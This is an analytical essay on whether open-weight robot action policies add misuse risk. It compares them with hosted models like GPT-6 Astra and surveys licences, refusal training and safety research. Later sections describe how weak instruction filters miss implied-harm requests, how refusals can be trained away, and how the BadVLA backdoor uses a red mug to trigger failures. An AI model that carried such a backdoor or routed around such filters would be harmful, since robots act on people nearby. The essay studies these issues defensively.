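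These scores depend on clear instructions. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found that vaguer wording cut FLUX 3 Action's score to 28.4 per cent and π0.5's to 15.2 per cent. The team also tested both models on a real robot arm, with nine attempts at each of 12 tasks. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 49 of its 108 attempts and π0.5 in 30. When told to put away every tool except the hammer, both sometimes picked up the hammer.

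A policy's low reliability offers some protection against deliberate harm, though it makes accidents more likely. An attacker may get only one chance, whereas café staff can pick up a dropped mug and let the arm try again. A robot that grabs the wrong object also gives people time to notice. Fine-tuning weakens this protection, as the GR00T 2 figures show, at least for tasks that somebody can demonstrate in advance on the same robot in similar surroundings.

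### General models that control robots

Since September 2026, people have also been able to control a robot arm with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which they mostly use for writing, coding and operating computers. The model uses camera images to choose the arm's next movement. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, described how an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the arm cost about $150 and that the model put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

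People usually quote a score of 74.8 per cent on RoboLab-120 for GPT-6 Astra, far above Praxis-1's score. 易 attributed the figure to a study that NVIDIA released in October, and gave an average thinking time of 18.56 seconds per action. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute the same score to a system called Astranomy, which its developers tested outside the benchmark's public leaderboard. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls Astranomy an online blog. Astranomy is therefore the original source, and probably the NVIDIA study that 易 had in mind.

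The score is for GPT-6 Astra combined with its "harness", the software that sends the model pictures and turns its answers into movement. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model scored 57.1 per cent with the benchmark's standard budget and 69.2 per cent with ten times that budget. Wu and colleagues got 83.3 per cent from it with a harness that can also use a VLA's suggestions. The best result comes from Apple's harness, AMP1, running Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

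| Controller | Can anyone download the model? | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon with AMP1 | No | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Embo-Harness | No | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with AMP1 | No | 82.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Astranomy | No | 74.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten times the standard budget | No | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard budget | No | 57.1% |
| Praxis-1 | Yes | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | Yes | 42.9% |
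| π0.5 | Yes | 28.0% |

None of the general models had demonstrations of these tasks. On Apple's real arm, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the open policies, because Apple let Claude clear the error and continue when the arm's controller stopped it, while the same kind of stop ended the other models' attempts. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the open policies also picked up the wrong things.

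### Slow and expensive, for now

An independent test supports the 18-second figure. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a different benchmark, which requires a robot to remember what it has seen. The model succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, took 18.3 seconds per call and cost 39 cents per attempt. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese article on the model's effect on the robotics industry, reported a much higher cost for putting a pen in a holder, which took four hours and $55. It also noted that one BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load each part, which is enough time for the model to make two decisions.

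Many benchmarks hide this problem because the simulation pauses while the model computes. When *Roboclock* (2026) counted that time, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 19.0 to 3.0 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 18.2 to 8.2 per cent. In a simpler demonstration reported by 机器之心, GPT-6 Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, 50 times a second, and kept going for only five seconds.

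Open policies are much faster than GPT-6 Astra. π0 computes a movement in 73 milliseconds. GR00T 2 Turbo, a smaller version of NVIDIA's model that runs on a humanoid's own computer, takes about 124 milliseconds, roughly 1/150 of the time GPT-6 Astra needs. Most people could step away from an arm that pauses for 18 seconds between movements, but they would have less time to avoid a faster robot.

The general models are improving quickly, though. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reported results from XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company that tests models on real two-armed robots. The test had 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 per cent. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

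### What hosted models do to the comparison

Anyone with an OpenAI account and a cheap robot arm can now get better results on many tasks than with Praxis-1, without recording any demonstrations. Before September, a developer could believe that withholding a robot policy kept a rare ability from attackers, but keeping π0 or Praxis-1 private would now deny them much less skill than it would have a year ago.

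A hosted model may refuse a harmful instruction, and its host can keep records and close the attacker's account. Nobody supervises a downloaded policy, so an attacker might choose it for privacy even though it is clumsier than a hosted model.

Running a downloaded policy avoids a host's supervision, so open weights add the most risk where hosts are good at catching misuse and almost none where they are bad at it. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that this supervision works. DeepMind's robot planner, for instance, let through about a fifth of disguised harmful requests. Many harmful instructions also sound harmless without any disguise. "Push the box off the shelf" is dangerous only if someone is standing underneath. A general model could notice the person in the image, but a policy like π0 isn't trained to stop for that reason.

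Open policies may also make general models better at robot tasks. On a set of 20 RoboLab tasks, Wu and colleagues had a VLA propose each movement and GPT-6 Astra correct it. This succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 60 attempts, compared with 90.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra alone, a difference of only four attempts. When GPT-6 Astra could instead hand control to the VLA, the rate fell to 58.3 per cent because it relied on the VLA too much. Someone who combined the two this way would again be under the supervision of GPT-6 Astra's host.

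General models also help with the work that comes before any movement. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment Project Fetch, eight employees without much robotics experience tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. They were split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Anthropic's model, Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its advantage was particularly large in connecting to the robot and reading its sensors. Two teams are far too few for a precise estimate, and all the participants worked for the company that makes Claude. But connecting to an unfamiliar robot might stop an amateur, and a downloaded policy doesn't do it for them.

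### Defences at the robot

Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally not feasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a phone, and more practical to act against versions tuned to make abusive pictures. The same approach could work for robots. A site such as Hugging Face could remove a checkpoint fine-tuned for a plainly harmful task.

Open language models can help defenders find software flaws, but it is harder to see how a copy of π0 would protect anyone from a robot. The useful defences are physical, such as force limits, fences and stop buttons. Assault is also a crime when it is committed with a robot.

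Physical defences are better at preventing accidents than at stopping deliberate misuse by the robot's owner. Apple had a good reason to let Claude restart the arm after too much force stopped it, since most of these stops came from harmless bumps against a table or bin. But a force limit that software can reset is a weak barrier against someone who controls the software.

### Why the risk could grow

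The best argument against open release rests on the expectation that robots will become cheaper and policies better. Ten robots under remote control need ten operators. With a policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, one person could supervise all ten and step in for one attempt in twenty. With Praxis-1's score on RoboLab, that person would have to step in more than half the time, which is hardly better than remote control. The number of robots one attacker could use therefore depends heavily on reliability, which is improving.

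An attacker is also limited by the robots available. A $150 arm can paint, but it can't follow a person around a building. If capable humanoids became as common as cars, an attacker could buy several or try to take over those in other people's homes. The comparison with drones would then be less reassuring, because humanoids would already be indoors.

The rate of progress gives this argument some force. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index, in which general language models now hold the top two places. It measures progress by the odds that the best model outscores π0. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September. On one set of real robots, the best model still completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 each. Playground calculates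 that within a year it would complete nine in ten if the recent pace continued, or about a quarter if progress returned to the older pace. The recent pace has lasted only three months, which is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground sells evaluations of robot models.

Most of the recent jump came from hosted models, while specialised robot models have stayed on the slower trend. But the abilities of hosted models may spread beyond their hosts' controls. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest using a general model's experience to train small models that could run faster. If someone published the weights of such a model, downloaders would get much of the skill without the host's supervision. Open general models are also likely to improve, though the smaller ones still perform poorly. In *Roboclock*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B completed at most 1 per cent of tasks in the two set-ups reported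 here, and none when its thinking time counted.

These are better reasons to be cautious about future releases than to regret past ones. Existing copies of π0.5 won't become more reliable unless someone works on them further, and attackers will probably have access to better models by the time robots are common. The case for caution is stronger with GR00T 2, because if NVIDIA publishes the weights as planned, people will be able to download a policy that is both fast and, after five demonstrations, reliable on many tasks.

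### What the misuse record can show

Kapoor and colleagues could cite victims when they assessed the risk from image models. A similar record of harm from robot policies would be hard to compile, because developers know or disclose little about how people use their models. Police investigating an attack with a robot might not record which model controlled it, or whether a person did. Finding few or no known cases would therefore be weak evidence that misuse is rare.

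An experiment like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss could provide better evidence. A robot developer could give three teams harmless tasks that require the abilities an attacker would need, such as finding a particular mannequin in a cluttered room and touching its shoulder. One team would use the open policy, another a remote control and the third a hosted general model. If the first team needed as many people and as much time as the second, the policy would have added little.

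## Whether conditions still hold after the weights are downloaded

Someone who runs π0 on their own computer can ignore the licence, leave out the planner that would check instructions, and pass a copy to a friend. Physical Intelligence would probably never find out. Most conditions on open weights depend on the downloader's cooperation, and the protections that work without it are mostly on the robot.

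### What enforces each kind of condition

A developer enforces licence terms by suing. If a company built GR00T N1.5 into a commercial product, which NVIDIA's terms forbid, NVIDIA would have to find out, show that the product contains its weights and decide that a lawsuit was worth the money. Enforcement is plausible against a company with a sales team and a public product. It is much less plausible against a person who plans to injure someone and already risks prison for the assault. Use restrictions therefore work best on companies with something to lose, and those companies are unlikely to injure anyone deliberately.

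A technical guardrail works even if the developer knows nothing about the user, but only while the user keeps it in place. If the guardrail is a second model that screens instructions, the user can choose not to run it. Refusals trained into the weights take more effort to remove because the user has to train the model further, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

Tester agreements work only if the developer knows who has the model. A laboratory that wants Google DeepMind's next model may take the threat of losing access more seriously than a remote chance of a lawsuit. But DeepMind has no agreement with anyone who obtains a leaked copy. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked even though they were meant only for approved users.

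### What travels with a copy

People can also get open weights from another user, who may have converted them to a different format or trained them for a different robot. Whether that copy includes the original terms depends on how careful the user was.

The uploader of the *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint* included the two licences, the notice that Google requires and a description of how they changed the file format. They also told users to comply with both licences and with Google's Prohibited Use Policy. Hugging Face's card for a fine-tuned π0 is labelled "apache-2.0" and includes none of this, although both models descend from the same weights.

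A copy of GR00T N1.6 from the account qualia-robotics keeps the text of NVIDIA's model card, including the line that names the "Nvidia License". The card refers to separate "subcards" on safety, privacy and bias but doesn't include their contents. NVIDIA put its warning about functional safety on the safety subcard, so someone who reads only the main card will miss it.

The terms are hardest to work out in a third user's repository, which is based on GR00T N1.7 and has no licence label. Below some training notes, the user pasted NVIDIA's README for the code, including its statement that the model is under Apache 2.0. A company that relied on this copy would not know about the guardrail clause and the indemnity in the licence on NVIDIA's own model card. The confusion started with NVIDIA, whose README and model card give different licences for the model.

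These four pages show that a licence can be lost the first time a model is copied, but they are too few to show which practice is usual. Google requires people who share a modified Gemma model to pass on its restrictions, which works only if everyone in the chain complies. Someone who got the file without the terms could argue that they never agreed to them. Google might still have a claim against the person who left out the terms, if it could find them.

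### Behavioural-use licences

Google's restrictions on Gemma are behavioural-use clauses, which let people copy and modify a model but forbid using it for certain purposes. Licences with such clauses are often called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that they could make responsible use "legally enforceable", since developers could decide how others may repurpose their systems without waiting for legislation. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and the robotics model GRID.

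One objection is that the clauses are vague. Google's policy forbids using Gemma for "dangerous" activities, but a demolition robot is dangerous even when it does what its lawful owner wants. McDuff and colleagues support behavioural-use licences but accept part of this criticism, warning that without standard wording the licences may confuse users or lose their effect. They would still allow special restrictions in fields such as medicine. Such restrictions seem equally suitable for robots that work near people.

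The other objection is that developers can rarely enforce the clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), also by researchers sympathetic to these licences, calls for new ways to track whether users comply. Without them, a developer has little evidence to take to court. The problem is probably worse for robots than for chatbots, because anyone can test a public chatbot, but people outside a warehouse can't observe the policy running on a robot inside it.

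Supporters reply that enforcement is only part of the purpose. The 2020 paper presents licences as a way to build norms and as a complement to legislation. A clause can influence a company whose lawyers read it, even if nobody sues. It also gives the developer grounds to ask a site like Hugging Face to remove a checkpoint that someone has tuned for a forbidden use. These benefits are real, but they don't stop someone who has already saved the file from misusing it.

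### Whether action policies refuse anything

An action policy outputs only movements, so the closest it can come to refusing is to hold still or back away. In recent tests, policies that people can download mostly did neither.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave π0.5 five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and varied only the reason given for each. Some reasons were harmless. Others involved hurting a person or an animal, which the instruction implied, stated as a fact or announced outright. π0.5 completed 97.1 per cent of the tasks with a harmless reason and 95.4 per cent of those with an openly malicious one.

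A second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without a stated reason, but in none of the 560 runs that included a harmful or harmless one. The extra sentence made it fail even when the reason was harmless. A developer who tested only harmful requests could have mistaken this failure for caution.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired each hazardous task with a safe one that needs the same movements. For example, they paired putting a power bank on a stove with putting it on a tray. They fine-tuned π0 on safe tasks only and ran it on a real Franka arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. The model completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the hazardous ones. In simulation, four policies completed more hazardous tasks as they got better at the safe ones.

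*ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 policies on edited images of scenes where an action could injure someone. Ten of them, including π0 and GR00T N1, produced a movement every time. But the study counted almost any movement as unsafe, so a robot that pulled a knife away from a hand would also have failed. The result shows that these policies still move when shown a hazard, but not that every movement would have hurt someone.

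An attacker who downloads π0 or π0.5 therefore seems to have no refusals to remove. Any screening has to come from another program, and existing filters are weak. Karne and Balaji tried three built for chatbots. The filters caught 92 to 98 per cent of the openly malicious instructions but at most 6 per cent of those that only implied harm. Human readers recognised the intent in 82 per cent of the instructions that implied harm. Stricter settings caught more harmful instructions but also blocked more harmless ones.

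### Whether robot training erodes what the language model knew

These policies are built on models that learned a great deal about danger from the web, but they may have lost some of that knowledge. In *Actions as Language*, which concerns general ability rather than safety, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that training a vision-language model to produce actions often weakens its reasoning and understanding because robot recordings are so unlike the data it first learned from.

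Karne and Balaji trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones using only the numbers inside a model. The probe was almost perfect on PaliGemma, the model π0.5 is built on. On π0.5, its score was 0.20 lower for implied harm and 0.03 lower for openly stated harm, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A second family of models showed the same pattern with larger drops.

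This is decent evidence that robot training makes harmful intent harder to detect inside the model. But a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the probes on the original models, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary. Both policies had also been trained further for the simulator, which may have caused some of the loss in detectability. The experiment measured recognition of harm, not refusal, so it doesn't show that PaliGemma would have refused these requests before robot training.

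Chen and colleagues suggest that action training may suppress or bypass safety knowledge the model still has. They note that a vision-language model used as an outside judge recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their tests. But the judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, is not the model inside π0, so its success is weak evidence that π0 retains such knowledge. Chen and colleagues seem right to present the idea as a hypothesis.

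### Teaching a policy to refuse

Developers could train an action policy to refuse hazardous tasks before releasing it. Chen and colleagues generated examples in which the robot starts towards a hazardous task and then returns to a safe position, and mixed them in equal parts with ordinary demonstrations. On a real arm, π0's success on hazardous tasks fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, with no loss on safe ones. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were on tasks whose safe and hazardous versions looked or sounded alike.

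A policy that refuses a task at the start may not stop safely partway through. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task in simulation and then handed control to one trained to avoid it. Some policies that never turned on a stove when in control from the start did so almost every time when they took over partway. Others stopped but dropped the bottle they were holding. The team's own method teaches the robot to keep still and keep its grip, but it works only for tasks where holding still is safe, which the researchers checked in advance.

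| Study | Policy | Hazardous or forbidden tasks, before and after | Ordinary tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | π0 on a real arm | 39.6% → 0.4% completed | 46.0% → 47.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT in simulation | 99.7% → 1.3% completed after takeover | 99.2% → 96.9% on one set of tasks, 94.2% → 93.1% on another |
| Yin and colleagues | WoG, tested on images | 98.92% → 9.67% produced a movement | 73.7% → 64.1% on one simulated test |

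The table shows that a developer could add refusals with a modest loss of ability, and in one case with no loss. It can't show which method is best, because the three teams measured different things.

It is less clear how long such refusals would last after release. All three teams taught them alongside ordinary tasks, but a customer who downloads a robot model usually fine-tunes it on a new robot with no examples of refusal, and could weaken the safety training without meaning to. Under the guardrail clause in NVIDIA's 2025 licence, that customer might lose the right to use the model. Someone could also train the refusals away on purpose, so they would probably do more to prevent careless accidents than to stop a determined attacker.

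### The 2022 pledge against armed robots

Robot makers have also tried to set conditions on use. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, or the software that enables them, and not to support others in doing so. They also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation.

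The promise about software could matter for model releases, because a signatory that published an action policy under Apache 2.0 would be permitting weapons makers to use it. That is hard to reconcile with refusing to support them. But the letter has no penalties, and in it the companies say they don't object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) that the public also needed "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it".

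Unitree's robots have since appeared with guns. The risk-data company Kharon described a Chinese military video from April 2025 in which a robot dog with Unitree's Go2 logo fires an automatic rifle. TechRadar reported that an armed version of a newer model, the AS2-W, took part in a Chinese-Mongolian exercise in 2026. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that US Marines had also attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in 2023.

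None of this proves that Unitree broke its pledge. The company says that its robots are for civilian use and that it doesn't sell to China's military, and Kharon could not establish how the army got them. The promise to review customers looks weaker. Kharon found that in December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China, which does weapons research for the military, recorded that it had bought Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may not have seen that document, and checking every buyer would be a large job for a company that, by Martina's account, sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots last year.

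Unitree ships its products to customers it invoices, so it has some information about who is using them. A developer that lets anyone download a policy has less information about its users.

### What stays on the robot

Physical protections still work after the weights are downloaded because they are separate from the weights. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some altered policies sent commands so large that they reached the controller's limits in nearly every run, and the controller reduced them. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors doesn't depend on the policy either.

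How well these protections prevent misuse depends on who can change them. Nobody can make a weak motor strong by editing software. Most owners won't be able to get around a speed limit that the manufacturer has locked into the controller, but they can edit one in a settings file. On a home-built arm, the person who downloads the policy may also have installed the controller. Robot makers could lock more of these settings, though researchers who need to alter the controller would object.

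Even a locked controller can't detect the purpose of a movement. In one of the HazardArena tests, Chen and colleagues instructed a robot arm to make a hazardous handover to a soft mannequin that stood in for a baby. The arm had a restricted workspace, and an operator had an emergency stop within reach. After training on safe tasks only, π0 completed 82 per cent of these handovers. The robot didn't need to move too fast or leave its workspace. Similarly, a force limit wouldn't protect anyone from a rifle fixed to a robot's back.

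## Whether independent safety research needs open weights

Chen and colleagues could train π0 to avoid hazardous tasks because Physical Intelligence had published the model's weights. Nobody outside Google can try the same on Gemini Robotics without approval. Supporters of open release can therefore argue that it makes robots safer, because outsiders find faults the developer missed and test remedies. But some of this research only requires sending camera images to a policy and getting movements back, which a hosted service could provide.

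### What a hosted interface leaves out

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare two kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal calculations, so an auditor can also mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it.

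Someone with a robot policy's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel of a camera image would alter the robot's movement. They can record the policy's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to movement, and overwrite them to see what changes. They can retrain the policy with a penalty for collisions. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company hosting a model may have replaced it by then.

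Black-box tests also have advantages. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they show how a system would behave in practice, and auditors can reuse them when the developer changes the model's design. A factory inspector doesn't need the model's gradients to check whether a robot arm hits people.

### Checking developers' scores

Most robot developers report how often their policy completes a set of tasks. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) built software for repeating these measurements and tried it on six open models. Their main test was LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which one robot arm handles household objects. Each model made 2,000 attempts, and every score came within about two percentage points of the published one.

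Reproducing the reported scores was difficult. X-VLA, an open model with about a billion parameters, receives readings of the robot arm's position as well as camera images. When the team took those readings from the wrong source, X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8 to 42 per cent. In another test, GR00T N1.6 scored zero until the team reconstructed a reading that existed only in an internal version of the simulator. It then reached 59.7 per cent, eight points below the reported score.

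This is a safety problem as well as a scientific one, because an integrator could make the same mistakes on a real robot. Choi and colleagues also found that confusing two kinds of command, "move to this position" and "move by this amount", sent the simulated arm further and further off course. They found such errors by comparing intermediate values with those from the developers' reference code. A host would handle some of these settings, which would prevent some mistakes but make the host's own mistakes harder to find.

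A correct score can still mislead a buyer, because models that score equally on a standard test may not be equally reliable. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded on about 98 per cent of one set of LIBERO tasks. When the objects started in other places, which a third model handled well, π0.5 still succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time but X-VLA only 22.1 per cent.

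vla-eval measures only task success, as do the tests on NVIDIA's model card for GR00T N1.7. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that standard leaderboards still rank policies mainly by whether they reach the goal. A robot that breaks a glass while putting away a cup can therefore get a full score.

### Moved cameras and changed instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on the LIBERO tasks, changing one feature at a time. π0 succeeded 94.2 per cent of the time on the original tasks, but only 15.8 per cent with the camera moved and 6.6 per cent with the arm starting in a different position. With different lighting, it still succeeded 79.6 per cent of the time.

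Some models performed well with reworded instructions, apparently because their actions didn't depend on the instructions. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction. When the researchers changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success rates fell nearly to zero and the models tended to reach for the original object. Telling such a robot to leave a knife alone may therefore have no effect.

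The team then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts in varied scenes. This raised its success rate from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the starting position was changed.

Newer models do better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports a 66.0 per cent success rate with changed starting positions for a model that represents movements differently. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 completed 80 per cent of all the altered tasks without extra training, compared with 53.6 per cent for π0 a year earlier.

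The weakness remains, though. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested a version of GR00T N1.7, the first GR00T model that NVIDIA cleared for commercial use. Its success rate fell from 59.5 to 16.5 per cent as errors in the reported gripper position grew, a fault that a worn sensor could cause in a warehouse. Spelling mistakes in the instruction, which a hurried worker could make, lowered it from 61.0 to 42.5 per cent.

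### Looking inside a policy

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for the cause of this brittleness. They recorded π0.5's activations during one simulated task and wrote them into the model while it was running in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path from the first task. The effect was weaker in SmolVLA (52.1 per cent) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0 per cent). The full study covered six policies and more than 420,000 runs.

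They repeated the experiment on a real UR10e, an industrial arm, and moved the target block 10 to 15 centimetres after recording the activations. In all 50 runs the arm went to the block's old position. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing.

Grant and colleagues concluded that the activations they copied represented places more than objects. If so, a hand resting where the cup used to be could be at risk even when the cup is in plain view. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the researchers overwrote part of what the policy computed from its current camera images. But it offers an explanation for the LIBERO-Plus results that success rates alone could not provide.

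Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found features inside robot policies that are linked to speed and direction, and changed a robot's behaviour by adjusting them while the policy ran. This might one day help slow a robot near people, though a speed limit in the low-level controller is more dependable. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies related methods to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to find where these models process changes in wording.

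None of this work is possible through an interface that returns only movements.

### Hidden triggers

A model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a modified OpenVLA that worked normally in LIBERO until the camera showed a red mug. It completed 95 to 100 per cent of tasks without the mug, depending on the task set, and 0 to 5 per cent with the mug in view. The percentages come in steps of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 runs for each result. The backdoor also survived further fine-tuning.

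This attack succeeded only when the attacker controlled the training process, though people often describe it as poisoning the training data. Simply adding marked examples to the data produced a model that couldn't do any task. Later researchers have reported attacks through the data alone. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one that uses ordinary three-dimensional objects as triggers.

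BadVLA made the robot fail but did not steer it towards a chosen target. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports that most earlier backdoors were similarly limited, causing general failures or one fixed action such as opening the gripper. Such failures could still hurt someone, for example if the robot dropped a heavy box on them. Li and colleagues also describe newer attacks that aim for a specific movement.

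Open weights contribute to the risk of backdoors. The attacker in BadVLA starts from a public model, and anyone who downloads a fine-tuned checkpoint from a stranger could get a backdoor with it. But customers who pay a company to train a policy are also exposed. If the company also hosts the policy, they can't inspect the weights for tampering.

### Retraining for safety

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a policy to complete tasks while limiting damage. They started with SPOC, a model for mobile household robots that had learned entirely in simulation, and placed it in simulated homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects and hot stoves. Each safety violation added to a cost. In symbols, they looked for the policy $\pi$ that solves

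$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward for doing the task, $J_{c_i}$ is the expected cost of one type of violation and $b_i$ is the limit on that cost. During training, the method subtracts the costs from the reward and adjusts how heavily each one counts, so that the policy learns to stay within the limits. The team set the limit at a fifth of the cost that FLaRe, an earlier method which rewards only task success, had reached.

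| Task in simulated homes | Average safety cost, FLaRe → SafeVLA | Success rate, FLaRe → SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 → 1.9 | 82.2% → 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 → 0.4 | 91.2% → 92.8% |
| Find an object and pick it up | 43.4 → 8.1 | 60.5% → 63.7% |

When the team set practically impossible tasks, the FLaRe policy had an average cost of 71.68, largely from repeatedly bumping into things, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA. The hazards in the training homes also mattered. A policy trained with the same method in simple one-room homes had a cost of 5.01 on the first task, almost three times SafeVLA's. The team also ran SafeVLA on a real two-armed robot, but only as a demonstration.

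Zhang and colleagues published their models and test environment, and others have built on them. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the released policies with a new way of choosing among possible actions, using 532 simulated episodes across three kinds of task. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a different training method and reports safety costs 57 per cent lower on average than SafeVLA's. Neither team had to ask the original developers for access, which is good evidence that open release has practical value.

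Some safety methods need less access. *VLSA* (2025) proposes a layer that enforces safety constraints while the policy runs, without retraining it. A company could probably put such a layer around a closed policy if it could intercept the policy's commands before they reached the motors.

### Which models outsiders study

Li and colleagues found that most published attacks and defences use OpenVLA as their main target, and attributed this to its open weights. Across ten studies from 2025 and 2026, the choice of models is somewhat wider. One of them, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), compares the safety of four policies in simulation.

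| Study | Policies tested include | Could a hosted interface have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0 | For the tests, but not the retraining |
| Choi and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 | For the scores, but probably not for tracing errors |
| *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* | X-VLA, π0.5 | Yes |
| *LIBERO-MOR* | GR00T N1.7 | Yes |
| *ForesightSafety-VLA* | OpenVLA-OFT | Yes |
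| Grant and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 | No |
| Häon and colleagues | OpenVLA, a version of π0 | No |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | π0.5, GR00T N1.7 | No |
| *BadVLA* | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | SPOC | No |

At least six of the ten studies used OpenVLA or a version of it, at least six used a π model and at least four used GR00T. The sample is small and not random, but it fits the survey's finding that researchers study the models they can download.

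Researchers could in principle have run the main tests in about half of the studies through a hosted interface. But Choi and colleagues point out that most VLAs need fine-tuning for each benchmark, so outsiders can test only those with a suitable public checkpoint. A host would have to offer fine-tuning as well, as Physical Intelligence now does, and allow researchers to publish the results.

There appears to be no independent published study of the Gemini Robotics action models. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google researchers Choromanski, Devin and colleagues describe tests in a simulator based on the company's video-generation model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's own automated attempts to find weaknesses in the models.

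### ASIMOV as research without weights

Google DeepMind has supported outside research without publishing its robot weights. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version of the ASIMOV benchmark and compared constitutions, which are sets of safety rules in ordinary language that a developer puts at the start of a model's prompt. Automatically revising one constitution raised the model's agreement with the benchmark's safety judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

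Anyone can use these tests and rules with a model that answers in words, including a hosted one. A team building a planner for a hospital robot could use ASIMOV to compare several models and pick the one that best recognises hazards, without downloading any of them. For semantic safety, comparing models this way may be more useful than having the weights of an action policy that was never trained to judge danger.

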